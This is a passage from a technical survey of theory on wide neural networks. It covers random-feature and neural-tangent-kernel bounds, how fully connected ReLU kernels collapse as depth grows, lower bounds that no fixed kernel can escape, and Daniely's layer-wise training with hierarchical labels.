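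If the inputs are evenly spread, the same method learns functions of norm M in this kernel's space with about (M/ε)² weights. A network with r inputs and r hidden neurons has about r² weights, so for a fixed ε it can learn functions with M² of order r², up to logarithmic factors. This appears to meet the challenge of 2017, although only for such inputs and with the paired initialisation.

Daniely lists deeper networks as an open question but does not discuss the obstacle. Two steps of the proof clearly depend on having one hidden layer. One is the independence of the gradient features, which holds for the same reason as for ordinary random features. In a deeper network, the gradient for a lower weight depends on all the random weights above it, which the neurons share, so the gradient features are no longer independent.

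The other step assumes that inputs are evenly spread. But deeper layers take their input from the layer below, and the outputs of a ReLU layer have a correlation of about 0.318 even when its inputs are perpendicular. On average, about a third of the squared length of the outputs therefore lies in a single direction, whereas an even spread would put only 1/r of it there.

Researchers have since partly extended these results to deep networks. In 2022, Simone Bombari and colleagues proved sharp lower bounds on the smallest eigenvalue λ for deep networks that have smooth activations and close to the minimum number of weights.

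### Deep ReLU networks for classification

For classification, a margin can replace the smallest eigenvalue. The data have margin γ if there is a single direction in which moving the initial weights by one unit would raise the correct label's score by at least γ on every training example, if the network were exactly linear in its weights. This is a weaker assumption than a positive λ. Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky used it in 2020 to show that a width of order 1/γ⁸ is enough at depth two, with only a logarithmic dependence on the number of examples. Zixiang Chen and colleagues extended the result to deep ReLU networks.

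Li and colleagues improved the dependence on depth and the rate for the error on new data. They compare their result with those of Ji and Telgarsky, Chen and colleagues, Yunwen Lei and colleagues, and Hossein Taheri and colleagues. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Result | Networks | Width for training | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | ReLU, depth two | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²√n) |
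| Lei and colleagues | ReLU, depth two | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²n) |
| Chen and colleagues | ReLU, deep | L²²/γ⁸ | L^(3/2)/(γ√n), plus a term that shrinks with width |
| Taheri and colleagues | Smooth, deep | 1/γ^(6L + 4) | e^(O(L))/(γ²n) |
| Li and colleagues | ReLU, deep | L¹⁶/γ⁸ | L⁶/(γ²n) |

For ten hidden layers and γ = 0.1, the widths for deep networks are 10³⁰, 10⁶⁴ and 10²⁴, in the order of the table. The last figure applies only to training error. Li and colleagues' theorem about new data requires a width n³d times larger, a factor their comparison leaves out. With n = 1,000 examples in d = 100 dimensions, the width becomes 10³⁵.

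Removing the exponential dependence on depth required a new bound on how much the hidden outputs can change during training. Earlier proofs multiplied together the most that each layer could stretch its input, which gives a factor of Cᴸ for depth L. Li and colleagues show that for any finite set of inputs, the change is only of order L²·R/√r, where R is the distance the weights have moved. A covering argument then extends this to the whole sphere. The required width depends only on the logarithm of the number of points, so the final bound is polynomial in L.

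Their experiments used only depth-two networks, so they do not test the role of depth. The networks had width 128 and were trained on data whose label is the exclusive-or of two of the d coordinates. For these data 1/γ is of order d, and the theory predicts an error of order d²/n. The measured error was about 0.15·d²/n. The width required by the theorem includes a factor of 1/γ⁸, which for d = 6 is about 1.7 million if 1/γ equals d, so the predicted rate appears at widths far below those the theorem requires.

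### How close a trained network stays to its limit

Another question is how far a trained network of finite width is from its infinite-width limit. When an infinitely wide network is trained with the squared loss, its predictions are a linear function of its random initial outputs, so they remain a Gaussian process throughout training.

Mosig García and colleagues bounded the distance between this process and a trained network of finite width r. They consider networks with one hidden layer and bounded smooth activations, trained by gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. For a single test input, the squared Wasserstein-2 distance is at most of order (log r)/r, and the bound holds for training times that grow like any fixed power of the width. Before training, the best known rate for the squared distance is 1/r². With 10,000 neurons, taking square roots and ignoring constants, the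 bounds on the distance are about 0.03 after training and 0.0001 before it. Mosig García and colleagues suspect that much of this difference comes from the proof and that a finer analysis would improve the rate.

Their proof compares the trained network with its linearisation, the model that is linear in the weights around their initial values, and then the linearisation with the Gaussian process. They expect the second comparison to extend easily to deep networks, but the first would need a new proof. Since Wasserstein-2 distance averages over all initial weights, the proof also has to bound the error from rare draws for which the linearisation fails. These draws add a term to the bound that grows with the eighth power of the training time.

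Bounds that hold only with high probability can exclude such draws, and they are available for deep networks. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) proves one for the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification. Unlike the squared loss, this loss reaches its minimum only at infinite scores if each training example has a single correct class, so the weights keep moving and eventually leave the region where the linearisation is accurate.

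Adding a penalty on the distance between the current and initial weights prevents this. So does label smoothing, which means training towards probabilities that are positive for every class, for instance 0.98 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of two others. With either change, the network differs from its linearisation by at most order (log r)ᶜ/√r, at every input in a bounded region and at every time during training, where c depends on the architecture. With label smoothing and the usual form of the loss, this bound holds for the predicted probabilities but not necessarily for the raw scores, since adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The theorem applies once the width is "large enough", but gives no formula for that width.

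Li and colleagues avoid the problem of infinite scores by limiting training time. The weights need to move only about 2·log T/γ to bring the logistic loss down to 1/T, so a sufficiently wide network stays for all T steps within the region where their analysis holds.

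## What depth adds to the kernel

A wide enough random network approximates its conjugate kernel at any depth, but deeper networks need more width. The extra width is worthwhile only if the deep kernel is better than the kernel of a depth-two network. For fully connected ReLU networks, the two kernels are surprisingly alike, and the deep kernel becomes useless if the network has too many layers. Depth is more valuable when the connections are local.

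### Collapse with many layers

If L fully connected layers share a normalised activation, their kernel is the dual activation σ̂ applied L times to the correlation of the inputs. For the ReLU, a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.609, 0.684, 0.738 and 0.779 over the first four layers, and about 0.90 after ten. Inputs at right angles start with a correlation of 0 and reach 0.87 after ten layers, so the gap between the two correlations shrinks from 0.5 to 0.03.

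Daniely and colleagues proved in 2016 that every nonlinear activation has a similar effect. For each one there is a number α between 0 and 1 such that, for any two inputs with correlation strictly between −1 and 1, the kernel value tends to α as the number of layers grows. The proof needs only the power series of σ̂, whose coefficients b₀, b₁, b₂, … are non-negative and sum to 1:

- Between 0 and 1, the function σ̂(ρ) − ρ is convex, and it is zero at ρ = 1. It can therefore have at most one other zero there. Call this point α, or set α = 1 if it does not exist.
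- Below α, σ̂(ρ) is greater than ρ. Between α and 1, it is less than ρ but never less than α.
- The kernel value therefore moves steadily towards α, except that a negative value may first jump past it. A sequence that moves in one direction within bounds has a limit. Since σ̂ is continuous, σ̂ leaves this limit unchanged, so the limit must be α.

Liang and Tran-Bach explain the same result using probability. They consider a family that starts with one individual, in which each member has n children with probability bₙ. The kernel after L layers is the expected value of ρᶻ, where Z is the size of generation L. The average number of children per member is the slope of σ̂ at correlation 1. When this is at most 1, as for the ReLU, the family dies out, Z becomes 0, and the kernel tends to ρ⁰ = 1. When it is greater than 1, the family either dies out or grows without limit. If it grows, ρᶻ tends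 to 0, so α is the probability that the family dies out. This probability is about 0.76 for the GELU. It is 0 for a nonlinear activation with mean zero, because then b₀ = 0 and every member has at least one child.

The ReLU kernel approaches 1 slowly as the depth L grows, with the distance shrinking like 44/L². If the slope at correlation 1 is less than 1, the distance shrinks exponentially. Daniely and colleagues note that most deep architectures they knew of had no more than five fully connected layers in a row.

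### Predictions from a collapsed kernel

The NTK collapses too. For ReLU networks without biases, the ratio of the NTK to its value for identical inputs tends to 1/4 for every pair of different inputs as depth grows. Fitting n training labels exactly with this limiting kernel gives the same prediction at every new input, the sum of the labels divided by n + 3, which is roughly the average label.

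This calculation fixes the training set, trains to the end and then lets the depth go to infinity. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) instead lets the depth and training time grow with the size of the dataset. It shows that, at suitable growth rates, the output of an infinitely wide ReLU network remains stable and still depends on the input. The inputs can be any distinct points on the sphere, whereas earlier results of this kind required a distribution with a density. The width must grow much faster than the depth, which rules out the random fluctuations that Hanin and Nica studied. The result answers one objection to very deep kernels but gives no reason to prefer them to shallow ones.

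The same paper questions the common view that very wide networks learn no features in the NTK regime. In its experiments, the change in each hidden neuron's output vanishes as the width grows, but the total change across the last hidden layer does not. As in Daniely's 2017 proof, the kernel can still be nearly constant, because the total change is small compared with the length of the layer's output vector.

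### One layer in place of two

A single fully connected layer with dual activation σ̂₂(σ̂₁(ρ)) can replace two, as Daniely and colleagues remarked, and the square roots of the dual's coefficients give the Hermite coefficients of its activation. For two ReLU layers the series is

σ̂(σ̂(ρ)) = 0.494 + 0.302ρ + 0.138ρ² + 0.029ρ³ + …,

so one layer with the activation

0.703 + 0.549h₁(z) + 0.371h₂(z) + 0.171h₃(z) + …

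has the same kernel. Liang and Tran-Bach turned this into an algorithm that compresses any number of layers into one.

For inputs of length 1, the conjugate kernel of any fully connected network is also the conjugate kernel of some depth-two network, so adding layers has the same effect on this kernel as changing the activation. This equivalence does not extend to the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which also depends on the gradients of the inner layers.

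The replacement activation is usually an unfamiliar one, so this leaves open whether deep ReLU networks have better kernels than shallow ReLU networks.

### The same functions at every depth

Two papers answered this question independently for inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions. Bietti and Bach computed how fast the kernel's eigenvalues decay in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (2020). The eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics, which play the role of sines and cosines on the sphere, with the degree k as the frequency. Two kernels whose eigenvalues are all within constant factors of each other have kernel spaces that contain the same functions.

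The decay depends on how smooth the kernel is. As a function of the correlation, it is infinitely differentiable everywhere except possibly at 1 and −1. Suppose that near 1 it has the form

κ(1 − t) = (a polynomial in t) + c·t^ν + smaller terms,

where ν is not a whole number, and that its behaviour near −1 is no rougher. The eigenvalues then fall like k^(−(d + 2ν − 1)), apart from possible cancellations at even or odd degrees. For one ReLU layer,

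σ̂(1 − t) = 1 − t + c·t^(3/2) + …, with c = 2√2/(3π), or about 0.30.

Applying σ̂ again gives 1 − t + 2c·t^(3/2) + …, and after L layers the coefficient of t^(3/2) is Lc. The exponent remains 3/2, so the eigenvalues of the conjugate kernel fall like k^(−(d + 2)) at every depth. The NTK also contains the dual of the step activation, which adds a t^(1/2) term. The NTK's eigenvalues therefore fall more slowly, like k^(−d), again at every depth.

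Depth two differs slightly because, with one ReLU layer and no biases, the terms at 1 and −1 have the same size and cancel at odd degrees, so the kernel space contains almost no odd functions. A second layer doubles the term at 1 and halves the one at −1, so they no longer cancel. Simple changes to the shallow network also prevent the cancellation. Bietti and Bach suggest giving each random neuron the outputs σ(w·x), x₁σ(w·x), …, x_dσ(w·x), which multiplies the kernel by 1 + x·x′. They conclude that, for uniformly distributed inputs, random features with one hidden layer approximate the deep ReLU kernels as efficiently as any features can, up to constants.

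*Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (Chen and Xu, 2020) compared the NTK with the Laplace kernel exp(−c‖x − x′‖), which involves no network. On the sphere the Laplace kernel is a function of √(1 − ρ), so it has the same exponent of 1/2 as the NTK. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) had already shown that the NTK's space contains every function in the Laplace kernel's space, with equality at depth two. Chen and Xu proved the reverse inclusion for deeper ReLU networks. The power series coefficients of both kernels decay like n^(−3/2), so subtracting the NTK from a large enough multiple of the Laplace kernel leaves only non-negative coefficients. By Schoenberg's theorem the difference is a kernel, which implies the inclusion. Their networks can have biases that start at zero and train with the weights. At depth two the equality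 needs these biases, for the reason above.

These theorems are specific to the ReLU. With the step activation, each further layer halves ν, so the kernel gets rougher and its space grows. However, gradient descent cannot train the inner layers of such a network because their gradients are zero. The quadratic activation gives the kernel (x·x′)² with one hidden layer and (x·x′)⁴ with two, so the second layer adds polynomials of degree four.

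Bietti and Bach also tested the ReLU kernels on two sets of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST), with 50,000 training examples each. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Depth | MNIST, conjugate kernel | MNIST, NTK | Fashion-MNIST, conjugate kernel | Fashion-MNIST, NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.60 | 98.49 | 90.75 | 90.65 |
| 3 | 98.67 | 98.53 | 90.87 | 90.62 |
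| 4 | 98.66 | 98.49 | 90.89 | 90.55 |
| 5 | 98.65 | 98.46 | 90.88 | 90.50 |

The Laplace kernel reached 98.39 and 90.38 per cent. Another experiment used actual random ReLU layers on artificial four-dimensional data, with √n neurons for n examples. One random layer predicted better than two, despite having fewer weights.

### Equal spaces, unequal norms

Two kernels can have the same function space and still assign very different norms to the same function, and the norm determines how many examples a learner needs. The theorems guarantee only that the norms agree up to constant factors, which can depend on the depth and the dimension.

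In the earlier example of inputs made of 100 signs, a single coordinate has norm 14 with one ReLU layer, because the coefficient of ρ in the kernel is 0.5. After ten layers, the coefficient is only 0.034 and the norm is about 54, so the standard bound of (M/ε)² examples, with ε = 0.1, rises from 20,000 to about 300,000. Much of this increase comes from the large constant term in the deep kernel, which a learner can remove. If one subtracts the constant from both kernels and rescales them, the deep kernel needs only about 2.8 times as many examples as the one-layer kernel. Depth can also lower the norm of more complicated functions. A product of three coordinates is not in the space of one ReLU layer without biases, but with two layers it has a norm of about 2,400.

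The decay rates also describe the limit of high degrees, which may be irrelevant in high dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and in 784 dimensions there are about 308,000 independent spherical harmonics of degree two. If the images were spread evenly over the sphere, 50,000 examples would not be enough to learn them all, let alone those of higher degree. Real images are far from evenly spread, but the similar accuracies in the table are still only weak evidence for the theorem about eigenvalues.

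The Laplace kernel and the NTK are also different functions. *An Empirical Analysis of the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) tried to match them by adjusting the Laplace kernel's length scale, and found discrepancies for a depth-three NTK. A direct calculation illustrates their size. The depth-three NTK without biases, scaled to equal 1 for identical inputs, is 0.229 for perpendicular inputs. A Laplace kernel chosen to match that value is 0.352 at correlation 0.5, while the NTK is 0.450.

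### Conditioning

Depth can also make a kernel easier to train with. The condition number of a kernel matrix is the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, and gradient descent is slow when this ratio is large. In 2020, Agarwal, Awasthi and Kale proved that depth improves the conditioning if the activation has mean 0 and mean square 1.

Shifting and rescaling the ReLU to meet these conditions gives its dual a slope of 1.47 at correlation 1, so each layer moves nearly identical inputs apart. Two inputs with correlation 0.99 initially have a kernel matrix with condition number 199. After ten layers, their correlation is 0.78 and the condition number is 8. After 20 layers, the condition number is about 1.4.

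Liang and Tran-Bach calculated that, for n inputs packed as densely as possible on a sphere of fixed dimension, a depth of order log n is necessary and sufficient to bring all the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix close to 1.

But a kernel matrix with all its eigenvalues near 1 is close to the identity, which is the collapsed kernel with α = 0. The 20-layer network fits both training examples quickly because it treats them as almost unrelated, although their correlation is 0.99. For the same reason, learning the label of one barely helps the network predict the label of the other.

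Liang and Tran-Bach saw both effects in experiments with their compressed activations. As they added layers, the condition number fell, and accuracy on new data usually fell too. On CIFAR-10, with 2,048 random features and a trained output layer, the ReLU's test accuracy was 47 per cent with one layer, 39 with four and 30 with eight. Part of this decline may come from the method, since they kept only terms up to degree 20 and the average degree of the eight-layer kernel is about 21. For the sigmoid, which is almost linear after shifting and rescaling, accuracy rose from 43 to 44 per cent.

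### Designing networks that do not collapse

Residual connections slow the collapse because they mix the identity into each layer's dual. If 90 per cent of the signal bypasses the activation, the slope of the shifted ReLU's dual at correlation 1 falls from 1.47 to 1.05. Over 50 layers the slopes multiply to about 10, compared with 200 million without the bypass.

In Deep Kernel Shaping, Martens and colleagues change the activations instead. They show that the value of a network's kernel at correlation 0 and its slope at correlation 1 largely determine how far the kernel is from the identity function. The power series shows why. If the value at 0 is zero, the coefficients of ρ, ρ², ρ³, … sum to 1. The slope at 1 is the sum of these coefficients, each multiplied by its exponent. Every exponent after the first is at least 2, so if the slope is S, the coefficient of ρ is at least 2 − S. With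 S = 1.5, a positive correlation keeps at least half of its size, however many layers the network has.

In a plain network of 50 layers, a total slope of 1.5 allows each layer a slope of only 1.008. Normalised tanh has a slope of 1.18, which would multiply to about 3,900 over 50 layers. The method therefore scales and shifts the input and output of each activation by amounts that depend on the structure of the whole network, which can still represent the same functions. The activations must not become too close to linear, because the weights would then have to move very far before the network behaved nonlinearly.

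Martens and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. With SGD, networks without normalisation layers matched the training speed of standard networks only if they kept their residual connections. Networks with neither needed a stronger optimiser to match that speed, such as K-FAC, which uses approximate curvature information. K-FAC was not enough without the method, even when combined with earlier initialisation methods. The method worked for many activations, including the sigmoid, which usually performs very badly in deep networks.

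The results indicate that a collapsed kernel at initialisation is an obstacle to training. They do not measure how well the initial kernel would predict, because these networks train all their layers.

### Local connections

The equality theorems apply to kernels that depend only on x·x′. The kernel of a convolutional network also depends on where two inputs agree. Bietti and Bach say that their results do not rule out benefits of depth for other architectures.

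In the earlier example of a product of four adjacent signs out of 100, adding a convolutional layer reduced the required number of examples from about 30 billion to 8 million. For n signs, this number grows like n⁴ for the fully connected network and like n for the convolutional one, so with 1,000 signs they need about 300 trillion and 80 million examples respectively. Adding fully connected layers cannot make up the difference, because the bound for 100 signs is at least about 400 million for any number of such layers and any activations.

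On CIFAR-10, the best directly sampled convolutional kernel was also about 13 percentage points more accurate than the directly sampled fully connected one.

Depth and locality can also work together. Suppose the target is the product of eight out of 100 signs, which lie in two widely separated blocks of four adjacent signs. A convolutional layer with windows of four, followed only by a linear output, cannot represent this function because it can only add up functions of single windows. A second ReLU layer can multiply the results from two windows, which gives the target a norm of at most about 73,000. With a single fully connected ReLU layer the norm is about 10 million, and no stack of fully connected layers brings it below about 500,000. A norm of 73,000 is still far too large for practical learning, but it reduces the required number of examples by a factor of about 20,000 compared with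 the single fully connected layer.

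## What no fixed kernel can explain

The architecture and initialisation determine the conjugate kernel and the infinite-width NTK, so the functions with moderate norm are fixed before training starts. Two papers from 2019 proved that some very simple functions, including a single ReLU neuron, are therefore out of reach. A network that adapts its features to the data can learn them. Concentration of measure also helps to analyse such networks, provided that the analysis lets each layer's kernel depend on what the layers below have learned.

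### Approximating one neuron

Yehudai and Shamir, in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, considered the target max(0, w\*·x + b\*), where x is a standard normal vector in d dimensions. The learner may use any combination u₁f₁(x) + … + uᵣfᵣ(x) of features chosen without knowledge of the target. Their theorem says that there is a target of this kind, with w\* of length d² and b\* at most 6d³ + 1 in size, for which a mean squared error of 1/50 or less requires

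r·max|uᵢ| ≥ e^(cd)/(48d²),

with high probability over the features, where c is an unspecified positive constant. So either the number of features or the largest output weight must grow exponentially with the dimension. Earlier papers had shown that gradient methods learn such targets efficiently when they train a single ReLU neuron directly.

Fixed random features can miss much of even a linear target. Suppose the target is w\*·x in d dimensions and the features are r random linear functions of x, with r < d. Their combinations form a random r-dimensional subspace, and projecting w\* onto it keeps, on average, a fraction r/d of its squared length. With 50 features in 100 dimensions, half of the squared length is lost on average, whereas one trainable linear neuron can represent the whole target.

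For the ReLU, the proof uses a function that is much harder to hit by chance:

- Take a triangle wave ψ that moves between −1 and 1 with period 4, and apply it to w·x, where w has length d. For Gaussian x, the sum w·x has standard deviation d, so its typical range covers many periods when d is large.
- For any fixed function f, the squared correlation between f(x) and ψ(w·x), averaged over the direction of w, is at most 20·e^(−cd) times the mean square of f. Roughly speaking, there are exponentially many directions whose waves are nearly uncorrelated, and one function cannot correlate with many of them.
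- Features with moderate output weights are therefore nearly uncorrelated with the wave in a typical direction, and their error is at least about the wave's whole mean square.
- Apart from a constant, the wave is a weighted sum of about 6d² ReLU neurons with the same w and different biases. If the features could approximate each of these neurons closely, they could approximate the wave. At least one of the neurons must therefore be hard to approximate.

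When the features start with a random linear map that has no preferred direction, every direction of w\* has some bias that makes the target this hard.

Two steps of the printed proof need repair. The proof takes the wave's mean square to be at least d, but a triangle wave between −1 and 1 has a mean square of about 1/3. It also treats the errors of the 6d² neurons as uncorrelated when adding them up. With both steps corrected, the exponential bound still holds, but for weights of length d³ rather than d² and an error of about 1/500 rather than 1/50.

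In either version, the theorem concerns very accurate approximation. With d = 100 and the printed figures, the weighted sum inside the neuron has a standard deviation of 10,000, and the theorem rules out a root-mean-square error of 0.14. The bound also does not exclude approximations that use few features with enormous output weights. Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that this exception is unnecessary, and note that gradient descent would generally need exponentially many steps to reach such weights anyway.

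### Coarser errors and polynomial widths

*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) studies random features when the permitted error is a fixed fraction of the target. The inputs are uniform on a sphere in d dimensions, and the learner has unlimited data. With one hidden layer of r ≤ d^(2 − δ) random neurons, for some fixed δ > 0, random features do no better than linear regression on the raw inputs as d grows. In general, r ≤ d^(ℓ + 1 − δ) neurons fit at most the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree ℓ. The tangent features of the hidden weights reach one degree higher, because each neuron supplies d of them.

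They illustrated this with the sum of the squares of half the coordinates minus the sum of the squares of the other half. In simulations with 20 to 100 dimensions, random features predicted this function no better than a constant. Tangent features learned it given enough data, but failed on the sum of xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ over all coordinates. A depth-two network with about d neurons can represent both functions well if its hidden weights can be chosen to suit the function, for example with each neuron's weights pointing along one coordinate axis.

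For a single ReLU neuron without bias, the theorem gives a milder result than the exponential bound. According to the power series of the ReLU's dual activation, about 18 per cent of the neuron's mean square lies above degree one and about 2 per cent above degree two, with nothing at degree three. Far fewer than d² random neurons therefore leave at least 18 per cent of the mean square unexplained, and getting below 2 per cent takes on the order of d⁴. These widths are polynomial, but for d = 100, d⁴ is 100 million neurons.

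### A dimension count that covers any depth

The random features theorem is stated for depth two, but a dimension count gives a similar bound at every depth. Spherical harmonics divide the functions on the sphere by degree, with D_k ≈ dᵏ/k! linearly independent harmonics of degree k.

The r neurons of the last hidden layer span a space of at most r dimensions. If the first layer has Gaussian weights, rotating the inputs does not change the distribution of this space. On average, the space therefore captures the same share of every harmonic of degree k. The shares of the D_k harmonics in an orthonormal basis add up to at most r, so each is at most r/D_k. The number and width of the layers in between do not affect this bound.

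In 784 dimensions, D₂ is about 308,000. If the inputs are evenly spread, a random fully connected network of any depth with 30,000 neurons in its last hidden layer captures on average at most 10 per cent of a degree-two component.

The kernel norm gives the same threshold. For any rotation-invariant kernel with k(x, x) = 1, a harmonic of degree k with mean square 1 has a squared kernel norm of at least D_k. The depth-two upper bound of (M/ε)² features is then at least D_k/ε², so for a fixed degree and error, the upper and lower bounds can grow as the same power of d.

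Ghorbani and colleagues also proved that, even at infinite width, kernel ridge regression with at most d^(ℓ + 1 − δ) examples captures only polynomials of degree at most ℓ. This holds for every rotation-invariant kernel, including those of deep fully connected networks.

| Lower bound | What must be large | Deep random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Yehudai and Shamir, every direction of w\* | Width times largest output weight | Covered if the first layer is a random linear map without a preferred direction |
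| Yehudai and Shamir, some w\* | Width times largest output weight | Covered for any architecture |
| Ghorbani and colleagues, random features | Width | Depth two as stated, any fully connected network by the dimension count |
| Ghorbani and colleagues, tangent features | Width | Depth two only |
| Ghorbani and colleagues, kernel regression | Number of examples | Covered if the kernel is rotation-invariant |

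The bounds that rely on rotations don't apply to a convolutional network, because its wiring singles out groups of neighbouring coordinates. The second bound in the table still applies, but it guarantees only that some neuron is hard, possibly one of no practical interest.

### Where fixed kernels still do well

These bounds assume that inputs are spread evenly in all directions, which real images are not. The fully connected ReLU kernels classified more than 98 per cent of MNIST digits correctly, and the best convolutional kernel that Daniely and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 came within about four percentage points of the best trained network. The theorems show that a theory with a fixed kernel cannot explain everything that gradient descent can learn, but they do not show that kernels predict badly in practice.

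*Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (Schröder, Cui and colleagues, 2023) also gives exact formulas for the test error of networks with any fixed number of random hidden layers and a trained output layer. As the number of examples, the input dimension and all the widths go to infinity in fixed proportions, the test error approaches a definite number, which one can compute layer by layer from the activations, the proportions and the strength of the penalty.

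The formula relies on a simplification. If Ω is the covariance matrix of one layer's outputs, and the next layer has weights W and a normalised activation with mean zero, the next covariance is approximately

a₁²·WΩWᵀ/r + (1 − a₁²)·I,

where r is the width of the lower layer, the entries of W have variance 1, I is the identity matrix, and a₁ is the activation's first Hermite coefficient. As far as covariances are concerned, each layer acts like a linear layer with added noise. For normalised tanh, a₁² is about 0.93, so after ten layers roughly half of the variance still depends linearly on the input and the rest acts as noise.

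This agrees with the lower bounds. Widths and sample sizes proportional to d are far below d², so the learner cannot fit the nonlinear part of the features, which effectively becomes noise. The noise is somewhat useful because it acts like an extra penalty on large output weights.

Schröder and colleagues proved the formula for ridge regression when the target comes from a network with the same hidden weights as the learner, plus noise. This case is favourable because the learner already has the right features. They conjectured a similar formula for other targets and convex losses. The conjectured formula matched simulations with two random hidden layers, for both ridge and logistic regression, where the targets came from different networks with at most one hidden layer.

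### Random neurons on top of learned predictions

Daniely returned to the problem in January 2026 with a network whose kernel changes from layer to layer. Each training example has many labels, each either +1 or −1, and the labels form a hierarchy. First-level labels are simple functions of the input, and labels on each later level are simple functions of labels on the level before. An image might have labels for curved lines and dark regions, then for wheels and windows, and finally for a car.

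"Simple" means that some polynomial of bounded degree K, with coefficients of bounded size, has the same sign as the label and absolute value at least 1 on every input. Every function of K labels qualifies. For example, "x₁ and x₂ are both +1" equals the polynomial (x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ − 1)/2.

The network is a residual network made of many blocks. After the first block, which maps the input to a vector z with one coordinate per label, every block replaces z with

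z + W₂σ(W₁z + b).

The weights W₁ and biases b are random and never change. W₂ starts at zero, so an untrained block passes z on unchanged. At the end, a fixed orthogonal matrix turns z into one prediction for each label.

The algorithm trains the blocks in order, adjusting only W₂ in each to minimise the loss over all labels, with a small penalty on large weights. Since the later blocks still do nothing, the predictions are linear in W₂ and the problem is convex. The algorithm requires bounds on the number of levels and the complexity of the labels, but not information about which label belongs to which level.

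Each block is a depth-two problem, with the current predictions as its input. Its random neurons did not affect the training of earlier blocks, so given those trained blocks, the predictions on the training examples are fixed vectors and the neurons are independent random features of them. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the examples then show that some choice of W₂ approximates the required polynomials on every example. The 2016 proof also fixed the layers below before applying concentration, but those layers were random and untrained.

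### Why errors do not build up

In the 2016 proof, each layer could enlarge the errors it received. Daniely's blocks can reduce them because each block fits its output to the correct labels again.

This correction is necessary. Suppose that the network predicts 0.4 for both x₁ and x₂ when the true labels are +1. Both signs are correct, but the polynomial for "both are +1" gives (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.16 − 1)/2 = −0.02, which has the wrong sign. The next blocks can first improve the two predictions by approximating

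1.5t − 0.5t³,

which pushes every value t between −1 and 1, other than 0, towards its sign. Three applications take 0.4 to 0.57, 0.76 and 0.92. The polynomial for "both are +1" then gives 0.84, and the network can learn the next level.

The lengths of the hidden vectors, which complicated the 2016 proof, must be handled differently here because the predictions change during training. Daniely lets the biases supply almost all the variance of each neuron's sum, so the length of z hardly affects that variance. This makes the kernel norm larger, because the neurons now respond only weakly to z.

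The main theorem gives explicit sizes. Let s be the number of labels, n the number of examples and H the number of levels, with at least as many labels as input coordinates. Suppose that each label depends on at most K labels from the level before, or on K input signs at the first level. Then for fixed K, it is enough to have

- a number of blocks of order H·log n;
- a width of order s²ᴷ, up to logarithmic factors;
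- a number of examples of order H²·s²ᴷ⁺¹/ε for an error of ε, again up to logarithmic factors.

In the depth-two argument for accuracy at every input, the width grows with the fourth power of the kernel norm. A polynomial of degree K in s variables has a kernel norm of order s^(K/2), which gives the factor s²ᴷ.

The theorem requires a very large network. For K = 3 and a million examples, it requires about 10,000 blocks for each level of the hierarchy. With 100 labels, its formula gives a width of about 10⁴¹ neurons, ignoring constants and logarithms. Daniely considers these bounds far from optimal.

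### What the intermediate labels provide

Earlier guarantees for gradient training covered only functions that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute, and depth two is enough for nearly all of them. The hierarchical class is not limited to logarithmic depth. If every gate in any polynomial-size circuit has a label attached to its output, each label is a simple function of earlier ones, and the network learns the whole circuit in polynomial time, even if the circuit's depth is polynomial.

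The circuit could compute a cryptographic function, which a learner probably could not find from inputs and final outputs alone. The theorem does not contradict this, because the learner also gets the intermediate steps from the extra labels. The theorem's strongest assumption is that every example comes with the correct value of every label, but a photograph in an ordinary dataset may be labelled "dog" and not "animal". Daniely notes that other algorithms can learn hierarchical models from one positive label per example, but whether gradient training of neural networks can do so is an open question.

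He argues that people may supply such labels without knowing how their own judgments work. He models this as a circuit with d gates on each level, each depending on K gates of the level below. Each label is the majority vote of k randomly chosen gates, some with their signs reversed, and the teacher reveals no individual gates.

If each level has enough of these labels, the network can recover the gates by averaging. It finds a gate's value by adding up all the votes that include the gate, after reversing those in which the gate's sign was reversed. The gate tilts each of these votes slightly towards its own value, while the influence of the other gates averages out. By another concentration inequality, each level needs on the order of k²·d·log|X| labels, up to further logarithmic factors, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. With d = 100 gates per level, votes of k = 3 gates and inputs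 of 100 bits, this is about 60,000 labels.

Real concepts are unlikely to be random majorities, so this illustrates how useful labels could arise but isn't evidence that they do. The theorem also assumes an unusual loss, which is infinite for any prediction of the wrong sign, and training one block at a time, whereas people normally train all layers together.

### Random weights with a learned covariance

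*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023) models the neurons in each layer of a trained network as independent draws from a distribution that training has shaped. The distribution and the resulting kernel therefore both depend on the data.

Two training runs give different first-layer neurons, so second-layer weights learned on one set cannot be used directly with the other. But if both sets are large samples from the same distribution, their kernels nearly agree, and two lists of features with the same inner products differ only by a rotation. The rainbow model therefore extends beyond one hidden layer by assuming that the second layer's weights rotate in the same way, and it repeats this assumption at every layer. Given the layers below, the neurons in a layer are again independent, so the layer-by-layer argument applies.

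The main theorem covers activations with bounded slope and weight distributions with bounded fourth moments. It bounds the root-mean-square error of a finite network's output, after the rotations, by the product of a constant, the norm of the target and a sum with one term per layer. A layer of width r contributes r^(−η/2), where η depends on how fast the eigenvalues of its features decay and never exceeds 1/4. If the m-th eigenvalue falls like 1/m², then η = 1/6, and halving the bound requires layers 4,096 times as wide. Guth and colleagues suspect that the exponent could be twice as large, which would reduce this factor to 64.

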